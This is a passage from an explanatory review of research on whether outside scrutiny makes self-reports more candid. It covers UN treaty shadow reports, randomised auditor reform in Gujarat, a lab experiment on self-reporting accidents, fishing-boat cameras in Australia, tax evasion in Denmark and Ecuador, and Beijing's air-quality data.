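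Shadow reports could also make governments less candid. When the UN reviewed the treaty system in 2020, several governments complained that committees relied too much on outsiders' unverified information. Bulgaria wrote that unbalanced use of shadow reports could create mistrust between committees and states. These governments have an obvious interest in hearing less from their critics, but Creamer and Simmons take the concern seriously because research on persuasion suggests people are more open to those they trust. An official who expects a hostile hearing may prepare a defence and volunteer no information.

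### How Creamer and Simmons scored the reports

In their 2015 study, Creamer and Simmons scored every report that governments had submitted under the Convention against Torture. The *quality* score runs from 0 to 6 and has three parts:

- *Law* (0 to 2). A report gets 0 if it admits no gaps in the country's laws and institutions, or mentions one only in passing. It gets 2 if it acknowledges gaps systematically and describes changes made, under way or planned.
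- *Practice* (0 to 3). A report gets 0 if it says nothing about what happens in places such as prisons and police stations, and 1 if what it says is mostly favourable or neutral. It gets 2 if it acknowledges particular shortcomings as problems, and 3 if it discusses them systematically and sets out remedies.
- *Data* (0 or 1). A report gets the point if it contains at least one set of statistics relevant to the treaty.

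The 313 reports averaged 3.35 for quality, with a standard deviation of 1.90. A separate *responsiveness* score, from 0 to 3, measures how a government dealt with the committee's earlier criticism, so it applies only from the second report onward. The 197 later reports averaged 1.61 for responsiveness.

Creamer and Simmons say they measure how open a government is about its shortcomings, not how accurate its report is. A high score generally means that a government has admitted more, so a government does not earn one by claiming to comply with the treaty. The shortcomings can be small, such as too little food for prisoners or too little training for police.

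On this scale, a report that contains only good news about laws and practice, plus one relevant statistic, gets 2 points out of 6, so an average of 3.35 is less impressive than it looks. The top marks also require plans for improvement, so a government that admits a failing but offers no remedy scores lower than one that also promises reform.

The responsiveness score is an even poorer measure of candour. A government gets 2 of the 3 possible points for answering the committee's criticisms mostly by defending its existing policies, but only 1 for supplying the information requested without proposing any action. A whole report written like the American government's answer on solitary confinement could therefore earn 2 points while leaving out the number of prisoners in isolation.

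Like all scores based on text coding, these don't account for how many failings a government could have admitted. They are still useful for comparing reports over time, provided the failings have not changed too much.

### Two rising trends

In *The Proof Is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons extended the scoring to three more treaties: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the conventions on women's rights and the rights of the child. They scored each report's quality by how willing the government was to recognise shortcomings and set out specific measures to address them, and expressed each score as a share of the maximum. The article first appeared with incorrect charts of quality, responsiveness and the use of statistics, which Creamer and Simmons blamed on production errors. The journal has corrected the charts online.

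The earliest reports admitted little. Quality then improved under all four treaties, with a partial exception in more recent years for reports on civil and political rights and on children. Governments also responded more to earlier criticism, though less so under the civil and political covenant than under the other treaties. Statistics became more common. In 1990 fewer than 10 percent of reports on civil and political rights contained relevant figures, but that share rose clearly between about 1995 and 2005 and then fluctuated.

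Over part of the same period, the number of shadow reports per government report also grew. Creamer and Simmons think their count understates how many groups took part, because large coalitions often submit a single report. The details of each treaty give little reason to connect the two trends.

| Treaty | Years with quality scores | Shadow reports posted reliably from | Growth in shadow reports | Quality of government reports |
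|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights | 1977–2014 | about 2007 | large | rose, with a partial exception in recent years |
| Women's rights | 1982–2014 | about 2007 | large | rose |
| Torture | 1988–2011 | about 2007 | smaller | rose |
| Rights of the child | 1992–2014 | 2009 | smaller | rose, with a partial exception in recent years |

The two series overlap for only a few years: at most eight for the treaties on civil and political rights and on women's rights, six for the children's convention and five for the torture convention. Some of the improvement came before the overlap began. In their 2015 study, Creamer and Simmons noted that reports on torture had improved noticeably between 1994 and 2004, before the UN posted shadow reports reliably.

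Shadow reports may still have had influence in those years. Committee members were already citing outsiders' allegations in 1992, so groups were supplying information before anyone could count their reports online. But without a reliable count for the earlier period, nobody can use this series to test whether shadow reports contributed to the improvement. Some of the apparent growth after 2007 may also reflect more complete posting.

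A comparison across the four treaties also provides no evidence that shadow reports make states more candid. If they did, the quality of states' reports should have risen most steadily where shadow reporting grew fastest. Shadow reporting grew fast under both the women's rights convention and the civil and political covenant, but quality rose steadily under the convention and not the covenant. The two treaties with slower growth are split in the same way. Four treaties are too few to rule out an effect.

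Reports may also have improved for other reasons. Creamer and Simmons point out that the Committee against Torture had begun to make specific recommendations instead of expressing vague concern, and specific recommendations are easier to answer. The UN issued clearer reporting guidelines in 2004, though these can't explain earlier gains. Governments that submit several reports may also be more sincere, which would raise the average for later reports even if no government's own reports improved.

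First reports under the torture convention improved as well. A country's first report can't be a response to criticism of an earlier one, so something else must explain the improvement. Governments may have anticipated shadow reports, but they may also have copied the better reports that other countries had filed. Creamer and Simmons think copying is the more likely explanation, and found that governments were more likely to submit a report when their neighbours did.

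The scores are also hard to interpret because some governments submitted no report. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that pressure will silence some parties while making others candid. If shadow reports caused the most defensive governments to stop reporting, the average score would rise even if no government had become more candid. Missing reports have no score, so the scores can't distinguish this from a real improvement.

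Creamer and Simmons attribute the improvement in governments' candour mainly to *socialisation*, in which officials who deal repeatedly with the committees come to accept the committees' standards. They treat shadow reports as evidence of a different process, in which local groups use the review to press for better conduct. They state that they present no causal tests of these mechanisms. They do not claim that shadow reports made governments more candid, and citing the article as proof of this combines two findings that they kept separate.

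Their statistical work on the effects of reviews is about states' conduct. In two studies, countries that had gone through more reviews had less discrimination against women and fewer violations of people's physical safety. States that report did not start out with better records than states that don't. The effects are modest, and each review combines a self-report, the committee's questions, press coverage and usually some outside reports. Even if reviews improve conduct, the studies don't show how much of the improvement is due to outsiders.

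### Which governments write candid reports?

Creamer and Simmons also tested which characteristics of a country predict the quality of its reports on torture. Their regression used 283 reports and included a separate term for each country and for each year, so it compared reports by the same country at different times, after removing changes that affected all countries alike.

The explanatory variables were:

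- income per person and population
- whether the country had a national human rights institution
- how often its authorities used torture
- whether it allowed individuals to complain to the committee
- the share of human rights treaties it had ratified
- how democratic it was and, in a second version, whether it was a new democracy

None of the study's variables counts shadow reports or the groups that write them, so it can't show whether outside reports affect candour, although some of its results are indirectly relevant.

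More democratic governments wrote more candid reports. This fits the idea that outside criticism encourages candour, since civil liberties and a free press make it easier to criticise a government. The companies Marquis and Toffel studied also reported less selectively where civil liberties were stronger. But democracies may be more open for other reasons, such as laws on access to information. When Creamer and Simmons added the variable for new democracies, the coefficient on the level of democracy fell from 0.136 to 0.062 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

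New democracies stood out. They were less likely than other countries to submit a report, especially in the first two years after a political transition, but the reports they did submit were more candid and much more responsive. ("New" is a loose label here. It covers any democracy that had fallen below the study's threshold at some time since the Second World War or independence, so a country could still qualify decades after its transition.)

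One explanation from Creamer and Simmons is that a new government has good reason to describe its predecessor's abuses, because doing so distances it from the old regime, assigns blame and pleases the groups that helped it into power. The government then gets a high score for admitting someone else's failings, as with the American government's disclosure about a Pennsylvania state prison. Selection may also contribute, because a new democracy with something to hide can fail to report.

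Creamer and Simmons argue that autocracies have less domestic reason to be candid, because a government that can crush criticism at home gains little there from a transparent report. Yet autocratic governments did not systematically avoid reporting. How often a country's authorities used torture did not predict whether the country reported or how candid its report was. Readers therefore can't infer from how candid a report is whether a government tortures more or less than its neighbours.

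The closest measure of outside reporting is whether a country has a national human rights institution. In a simple comparison, countries with one scored about 1.1 points higher on quality. The difference disappeared in the full regression, but these countries were still more responsive to the committee's criticism. Creamer and Simmons can't tell whether this is because the institution pressures the government or helps officials write better answers. The responsiveness result comes from only 180 reports, in a model with a term for every country and year, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

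Adding the number of shadow reports to such a regression would not be enough to show whether they make governments more candid. Where a government suppresses criticism, local groups can't easily write shadow reports, and the government has little reason to be candid. Political freedom could therefore produce both shadow reports and candour even if neither affected the other. Evasive state reports may also attract more shadow reports. Caparas argues that governments' habit of concealing the main issues has given non-governmental organisations their reason to exist. If he is right, countries with the most shadow reports could have the least candid governments, and a simple comparison would make shadow reports look harmful.

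### Officials' reactions and later evidence

Research on how officials regard the review process gives another reason for doubt. Creamer and Simmons cite a study by Jasper Krommendijk of state reporting in three wealthy democracies, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland. Krommendijk concluded from interviews that officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the reviews. If officials in such countries regard a review as paperwork, the prospect of being contradicted in Geneva probably does little to change what they write.

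This is a problem for the socialisation account, which depends on officials taking the committees seriously. It matters less for the claim that outsiders create pressure at home, because an official can be unmoved by a committee and still worry about press coverage. Officials in these three countries may also be unusually hard to influence. They already face parliaments, courts and a free press, so the public may learn little from a shadow report that it couldn't learn elsewhere. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, objects that research on Western democracies leaves out the repressive countries where reviews could make the most difference.

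Schoner studied how repressive governments respond to a different kind of outside account, complaints from victims of abuse. Under the civil and political covenant, victims can file complaints against governments that have accepted the procedure, and the committee rules on whether a violation occurred. She found that governments committed fewer of the most severe physical abuses immediately after a ruling against them, but the improvement did not last. The effect came mainly from cases where civil society groups represented the victim. Filing a complaint had no such effect, and neither did a ruling that no violation had occurred.

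These results are about conduct rather than candour, and a ruling on one victim's complaint is more specific than a shadow report about a whole country. But they suggest that an outsider's accusation carries more weight once a credible body has endorsed it. If shadow reports work the same way, their effect on candour would depend on whether the committee repeats their claims, which can't be measured by counting shadow reports.

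A better test would follow individual failings from one government report to the next. A researcher could list the failings that the government left out of one report but shadow reports raised, note which of them the committee repeated in its concluding observations, and check which ones the government admitted in its next report. She would compare these with failings that the government also left out but no shadow report raised, taken from a source such as court judgments or prison inspections. Because the comparison is within one country and one pair of reports, differences in political freedom between countries would not distort it. The main remaining problem is that groups and committees probably choose the best-documented failings, which a government might have had to admit anyway.

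## Do audits produce the truth when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor?

Much of the theory so far assumes that the outsider tells the truth. An auditor has a reason not to if the audited party hires her, pays her and can replace her next year. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and private food safety auditors commonly work on those terms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the terms change.

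### The audit market in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has about 5 percent of the country's population but produces 19 percent of its registered manufacturing output, and it contains the country's two most polluted industrial clusters. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, because inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. Each plant chooses and pays the firm that audits it. The firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

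The scheme includes safeguards. Audit teams must have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board can decertify an auditor who files false reports. If a plant submits no audit, the board can close it or cut off its water and electricity.

These rules did not make the audits credible. Before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports, but lost the case.

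Many auditors also charged too little to have taken all the measurements they reported. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time, and the plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000. All the sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000.

### Four changes to the auditor's incentives

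The experiment covered 473 plants, all those in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire this kind of private auditor. The researchers worked with the board and put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a reformed system for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- *Assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
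- *Payment.* The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit.
- *Back-checks.* For a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, staff from independent engineering colleges returned to the plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
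- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. They gave the auditors no warning, and the results did not affect anyone's pay or go to the regulator. Under both systems, the researchers could therefore compare an auditor's figure with a second measurement of the same chimney or outlet.

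### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of the plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and droplets that come out of a boiler's chimney. They reported 73 percent of the plants as just within it, at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The back-checks found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

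The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please a client would have had no reason to hide such good results. The auditors seem to have invented many of their numbers, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that they did so because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

The table gives the results for all eight pollutants in the comparison, worked out from the study's regression estimates and rounded.

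| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-check readings within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. If nearly all the errors favoured the plant, the old audits correctly reported only about a third of the readings over the limit, while the reformed audits correctly reported more than four-fifths. In the terms of the disclosure models, the plant's chance of exposure therefore more than doubled.

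The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39 percent of the reformed plants just under the limit for particulate matter, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks. The 29 percent figure may be somewhat inaccurate for all plants under the old system, because the researchers chose which of these plants to back-check partly to include auditors who worked under both systems.

The reform also did not get more plants to file audits. About 30 percent filed none in a given year, and the rate was similar in both groups. Some of these plants disputed that the requirement applied to them, some had closed, and some risked a penalty. When the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plants that tended not to file, the estimated drop in false reports shrank only from 23 percentage points to 19. However, they could adjust only for characteristics that the regulator had on record.

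### The same auditors under two sets of rules

The results might reflect better auditors signing up for the reformed system, rather than how the researchers paid and checked them. To test this, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year (9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). They compared each firm's reports on plants that had hired it with its reports on plants assigned to it.

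The same audit firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant they were assigned to than at one that had hired them. The gap across all auditors was 15 points, so a change in who did the auditing doesn't explain the result. Neither does a lack of skill or equipment, since a firm that could measure correctly at one plant could presumably do so at another. The extra income is also an unlikely cause, because it would have helped the firm in all its work.

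A stricter comparison subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's reading, which removes any difference in how much the plants really polluted. By this measure, the reform raised reported pollution by 0.21 standard deviations across all auditors, enough to cancel nearly 70 percent of the under-reporting. Within the same audit firms, the estimate was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.10, so chance could account for it. The two estimates are close, and the stricter one uses about 1,100 readings instead of 13,000. The evidence is solid that the same firms reported more violations at assigned plants, but how much their accuracy improved is less certain.

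### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could also be due to chance. A plant can cut its pollution substantially and still be far above the limit. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Back-checks at plants with no further treatment of their effluent found an average of 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203.

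The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator used its severe penalties mostly against them. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to the dirtiest plants. The estimated average reduction also depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe the readings were real, because the same plants had been far over the limits before.

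Among plants that filed audits, the reduction was smaller and statistically insignificant. Duflo and colleagues think this supports the idea that especially dirty plants avoided filing under the old system. This resembles the silence that Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts, except that many plants withheld a report the law required.

### How far the result carries

The four changes were introduced together, and there were too few plants to test each one separately. They probably depend on one another. A flat fee does little if plants can still shop for a lenient auditor. Back-checks are weak if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients, and an auditor whom nobody checks can accept higher pay without changing how they audit.

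The timing of the accuracy bonus gives a little evidence that it had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. No such jump occurred under the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, and something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have mattered. Once the colleges had started checking plants under the old system, audit firms with a recently checked client reported more accurately at such plants.

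A regulator who adopted only random assignment, or only back-checks, could not count on getting the same results as Gujarat. The study also lasted just two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might in time collude with auditors. But they estimate that the package was cheap, at a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant, and very tentatively put its benefits at $7,300.

The same conflict of interest exists outside Gujarat, though its effects may be smaller. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also think that auditors with few competitors have more reputation to protect, but they add that recent American history shows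 that even this is not enough without oversight.

The study measured how accurately auditors reported and how much plants emitted. Its main limitation for the question of candour is that plants did not have to report their own pollution, so we don't know whether expecting an honest audit would have made them report it more honestly.

The old audits were in some ways closer to self-reports than to outside reports, because a plant that could dismiss an auditor for an honest reading had considerable control over her. On that view, the experiment shows what happens when a regulator replaces what is effectively a self-report with a real outside report. That helps the regulator, but it doesn't necessarily make the plant more candid.

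### When people report on themselves under threat of inspection

*Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012) measured self-reports directly in a laboratory experiment. The 115 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Queensland, played producers whose work could cause an accident. In each of 30 rounds they chose the probability of an accident, and a lower probability meant a lower profit. In the last 20 rounds, anyone who had an accident could report it and be fined $12, or conceal it and face a 50 percent chance of being inspected and fined $15.

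Concealment therefore cost $7.50 on average, $4.50 less than confession. The researchers set the fines this way so that honesty would conflict with profit. Confession would have given participants higher average earnings only if the chance of inspection had been above 80 percent or the fine for a reported accident had been below $7.50.

The experiment varied the form of the report. In the voluntary version, the computer asked participants after an accident whether they would like to report it. In the compulsory version, they had to file a report stating either "I had an accident" or "I did not have an accident". The money at stake was the same, but concealing an accident in the compulsory version required a false statement instead of an omission.

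Participants reported 20 percent of accidents in the compulsory version and 10 percent in the voluntary one. In a simple test on the averages, a gap that large would occur by chance 9 percent of the time if the two versions had the same effect. Regressions that follow each participant's decisions give somewhat stronger evidence of a difference. Overall, participants reported 15 percent of their accidents, and 47 percent of participants never reported any. Only five people always reported, all of them in the compulsory version.

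Compulsory reporting seems to have mainly affected participants who cheated in another part of the experiment. In that part, participants solved number puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins. Nobody checked until they had left, and a third took more than they had earned. These people reported 5 percent of accidents in the voluntary version and 18 percent in the compulsory one. Among those who had paid themselves honestly, the difference was smaller and could have been chance. Friesen and Gangadharan think that people who will leave something out, or even take a few extra dollars, may still dislike telling a blatant lie. They also consider the possibility that people in the voluntary version treated silence as the default and did nothing.

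The software recorded every accident, so the researchers had a full count of the unfavourable facts, which studies of real self-reports usually lack. The result also gives regulators a reason to ask direct questions. A form with a box for the number of prisoners in isolation would have forced the American government to give a figure, refuse openly or dispute the definition.

But the chance of inspection was 50 percent in every round, so the experiment can't show whether a greater threat of audit makes people more candid. The inspector also never made a mistake and had no client to please. Students risking a few dollars in a laboratory are not much like a company's lawyers, who may be better at avoiding a confession without lying.

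### Companies that turn themselves in

Real companies face a similar choice under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Audit Policy. As Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* explains, a company that reports its own violation can have certain penalties reduced or waived if it commits to policing itself from then on. The policy covers only violations that the company's mandatory monitoring would not have revealed.

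Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators took a company's disclosure of violations as a sign that it was policing itself effectively, and moved enforcement resources away from companies that had disclosed. On average this trust seems to have been justified. Toffel and Short report that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

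In a 2008 version of the study, the results depended more clearly on a facility's past compliance. Toffel and Short found strong evidence that facilities with clean records had fewer accidental toxic releases and fewer inspections after disclosing violations, but no evidence of either for facilities with a history of violations. Companies also chose whether to disclose, so those that did may already have been improving for other reasons.

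These are real self-reports with real consequences, which the Gujarat and laboratory studies could not provide. They also show that self-reports can affect outside checks. If regulators inspect candid companies less, a simple comparison could show more candour where there is less inspection, even if the threat of inspection makes companies candid.

The arrangement also lets a company disclose selectively, admitting a minor violation in the hope that inspectors won't look for a serious one. Pfaff and Sanchirico, cited by Friesen and Gangadharan, found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy were trivial compared with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered, and they suggest that some disclosures could be "red herrings". Part of the difference may arise because the policy offers no leniency for violations that mandatory monitoring would have caught. Better performance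 after a disclosure doesn't rule out selective disclosure, because a company can run its plants more cleanly and still conceal its worst past violation.

None of these three studies varied the honesty or likelihood of audits and then measured what the audited party said about itself. New rules in India could make such a study possible. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require auditors to be assigned to projects at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. However, the rules leave the fees to later guidelines, and another clause still refers to audits that a project's own developer assigns. A designated agency is to monitor the auditors' performance, but the clause on monitoring does not mention back-checks.

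The auditors' duties under the rules include verifying the "self-compliance reports" that projects submit. If the authorities introduced random assignment in some states before others and kept the original reports, a researcher could test whether companies admitted more violations once they could no longer choose their auditors.

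## What happens to a self-report when an outside record exists to compare it with?

Fishing skippers, taxpayers and city governments report figures about themselves, and sometimes someone else records the same figures. Researchers can then see how a self-report changes when the second record appears, or compare items that have a second record with items that don't. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the laboratory one allowed either comparison.

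### Cameras on fishing boats

Skippers in Australia's federally managed fisheries must use a daily logbook to record the fish they keep, the fish they throw back (*discards*), and any contact with protected animals such as turtles, dolphins and seals. They have some reason to leave out contact with protected animals. After researchers found that gillnet skippers off South Australia had under-reported their contacts with seals and sea lions, the Australian Fisheries Management Authority closed fishing grounds around sea lion colonies.

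On 1 July 2015 the authority began to require cameras and sensors on the more active boats in several fisheries. Analysts on shore aim to check a random tenth of each boat's hauls against its logbook, and the authority sends the skipper feedback. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compares logbooks from the first two years of monitoring with those from the six years before. It covers a longline fishery for tuna and swordfish off the east coast and a gillnet fishery for gummy shark in Bass Strait. To keep the comparison fair, it includes only boats that fished in all eight years, 28 in the first fishery and 16 in the second.

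The table gives average rates worked out from the study's regression estimates.

| What skippers reported | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **Longline fishery** | | |
| Target fish kept, per 1,000 hooks | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish discarded, per 1,000 hooks | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Unwanted species discarded, per 1,000 hooks | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Turtles, per million hooks | 2 | 12 |
| Seabirds, per million hooks | 0.6 | 5.4 |
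| **Gillnet fishery** | | |
| Gummy shark kept, per km of net | 12.7 | 14.6 |
| Gummy shark discarded, per km of net | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Unwanted species discarded, per km of net | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Dolphins, per 1,000 km of net | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Seals and sea lions, per 1,000 km of net | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Reported discards of target fish and of unwanted species roughly doubled in the longline fishery, and reports of most protected animals rose between six and twelve times. The number of fish that skippers reported keeping did not rise by a statistically significant amount in either fishery. Officials already verified the fish that boats landed, so the cameras gave skippers no new reason to report them accurately. (Longline skippers reported keeping fewer of the unwanted species, which Emery and colleagues think was probably due to the market.)

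Emery and colleagues can't rule out that the boats actually caught more of these animals, because they had no comparison group of similar boats without cameras. But they think it unlikely that so many species became easier to catch in the same two years while landings stayed steady. Turtles, seabirds and marine mammals also breed too slowly for their numbers to multiply that fast. If the cameras made crews more careful with protected animals, the true number of incidents fell, and reporting improved by more than the table suggests.

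It is harder to say whether the skippers became more honest or just more careful. Earlier researchers found that longline crews based in Hawaii under-reported blue sharks because they were too busy to write them down, and over-reported blue marlin because they mistook other fish for it. The Australian authority also defines an interaction as any physical contact that kills, injures or stresses a protected animal. A skipper might not have realised that a bird that flew away counted until an analyst told him.

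These explanations are less convincing for dolphins, since a crew would almost certainly notice a dead dolphin in its net. In an Australian sardine fishery, skippers reported only 3.6 percent of the dolphin encirclements that human observers recorded over the same period, and 1.9 percent of the deaths. Off South Australia, gillnet skippers reported 27 dolphin interactions in 2010/11, after the authority had put more observers and cameras on boats there, compared with 13 in the previous four years combined. Skippers therefore probably knew about some of the missing interactions and left them out.

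Fishers are known to behave differently with a human observer aboard, and observers sail on only some boats and trips, so a logbook from an observed trip may be poor evidence of what happens on the others. A camera stays on the boat, and the authority picks which hauls to review at random, so the skipper has to treat each haul as one that an analyst might watch.

In the gillnet fishery, skippers reported more dolphins and seals but no more of the unwanted fish they discarded, although the same cameras could see both. Emery and colleagues think the authority's own priorities may explain the difference. It had told the industry that it wanted better reporting of dolphins and sea lions. Six months after the cameras arrived, managers said that they would tolerate incomplete reports of discards. For the first ten months, skippers also had to give only the weight of their discards, so the researchers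 had to estimate some of the numbers. (The authority has since withdrawn its tolerance.)

A pilot project in Palau also suggests that recording alone does little. Longline boats with cameras reported about the same catches and discards as boats without them. Skippers could be punished for breaking the rules, but nobody audited their logbooks at random or sent them feedback. Palau and Australia differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Australian results did not depend on heavy penalties, because the authority had no general standard for an acceptable logbook and no general scheme of sanctions for a bad one. Regular comparison and feedback therefore seem to have had an effect by themselves.

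### Income that employers and banks also report

Within a single tax return, researchers can compare how people report income that employers or banks also report to the tax authority with how they report income that no one else reports. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

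The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat* puts the evasion rate at 0.3 percent for income that a third party also reported and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so total evasion was about 2 percent of income. Nearly nine-tenths of that evasion was in the 5 percent of income that only the taxpayer reported.

The researchers concluded that tax evasion is low in rich countries mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and less because taxpayers are morally reluctant to cheat, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a digest from NBER, an American economics research organisation. The gap between 0.3 and 37 percent doesn't prove this by itself, because people weren't randomly assigned to kinds of income. People who want to evade tax may choose self-employment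 because the income is easier to hide. Business income is also harder to calculate than a salary, so part of the 37 percent may be honest error. But auditors can miss income that left no trace, in which case the true rate was higher.

The randomized parts of the experiment are better evidence. Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited reported substantially more of their own income the next year. The threatening letters also raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher probability of an audit.

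A letter that threatens an audit gives taxpayers no information about what they earned, so those who reported more after receiving one must have used facts they already knew or could look up. The letters therefore come close to a randomised test of candour, whereas an actual audit might raise later reports by teaching people the rules. People admitted more when the chance of exposure was higher, which agrees with the disclosure theory for a party that has to file a report.

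Some people changed what they wrote about income that no outside party had reported to the authority, because an auditor might have found it.

### What Ecuadorian firms did with their costs

Companies pay income tax on profit, so they can reduce it by understating revenue or overstating costs. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines what happened when Ecuador's tax authority checked only revenue. The authority compared firms' past returns with third-party information and notified the firms whose reported revenue did not match.

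Most of the firms did not respond. Carrillo and colleagues link this to the authority's limited power to enforce its demands, and a firm that expects no penalty for silence has little reason to answer. The firms that did respond raised their reported revenue, matching the third-party estimate if the notice had included it. But these firms also added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of revenue they added, so total tax collection rose only slightly.

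Suppose a firm declared sales of $500,000 and costs of $450,000, and the authority then found evidence of $600,000 in sales. If the firm followed the average pattern, it would add $100,000 to its sales and $96,000 to its costs. Its declared profit would rise from $50,000 to $54,000, and at a tax rate of 25 percent it would owe another $1,000. If it had corrected only its sales, it would have owed another $25,000.

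The most natural reading is that the firms admitted the revenue the authority could prove and offset it by inflating their costs, which the authority couldn't check. If so, their reported revenue alone would make them look more candid than they were. However, some of the new costs may have been real. A firm that hides a sale may also hide what it paid for the goods, because an unexplained purchase would reveal the sale. When it later declares the sale, it has every reason to declare the purchase too. The 96-cent figure doesn't separate real costs from invented ones. If all the costs were real, though, these firms had earned only about four cents of profit on each dollar of hidden sales, which would have given them little reason to hide the sales.

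In a research brief on the study, Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to help poor countries collect much more tax. They think it could become useful as it covers more transactions and the authorities get better at checking the remaining items.

### Beijing's blue skies and the embassy's monitor

Governments report on their own air quality, and their officials' careers can depend on the figures. Chinese cities used to count "Blue Sky Days", on which the air quality index was 100 or less, and the count was part of local officials' performance assessments. In April 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing, whose officials' careers did not depend on the count, began publishing its own hourly readings on Twitter.

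*Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* (Stoerk, 2015) compared the city's readings with those from the US embassy. Until the end of 2012, the city reported suspiciously many days with a pollution index at or just below 100 and very few just above it. Taking cars off the road on borderline days could have produced this pattern honestly, but the cleaner air would then have shown up in the embassy's readings too, and those had no such gap.

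Stoerk also tested the readings against Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many large sets of naturally occurring numbers. The expected share for a first digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

or about 30 percent for 1 and less than 5 percent for 9. An official who changes a reading of 104 to 97 removes a 1 and adds a 9, so enough changes of this kind spoil the fit. The city's figures fitted the law poorly through 2012 and closely afterwards, while the embassy's fitted it equally well throughout. Neither test would detect an official who lowered all the readings by a similar amount, as Stoerk acknowledges.

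The dates make it hard to credit the embassy's monitor with the improvement. The suspicious pattern continued for more than four years after the embassy began publishing its readings. During that time, the embassy measured only PM2.5, the finest particles, while the city measured coarser particles (PM10) and two gases. The pattern disappeared when the city began to include PM2.5 in its index on 31 December 2012. Public criticism based on the embassy's readings may have contributed to that decision, but Stoerk doesn't test this. The change in the index could also have altered the pattern even if officials were no more honest than before. The official readings in Stoerk's study end on 18 March 2013, so his evidence for the improvement covers only eleven weeks.

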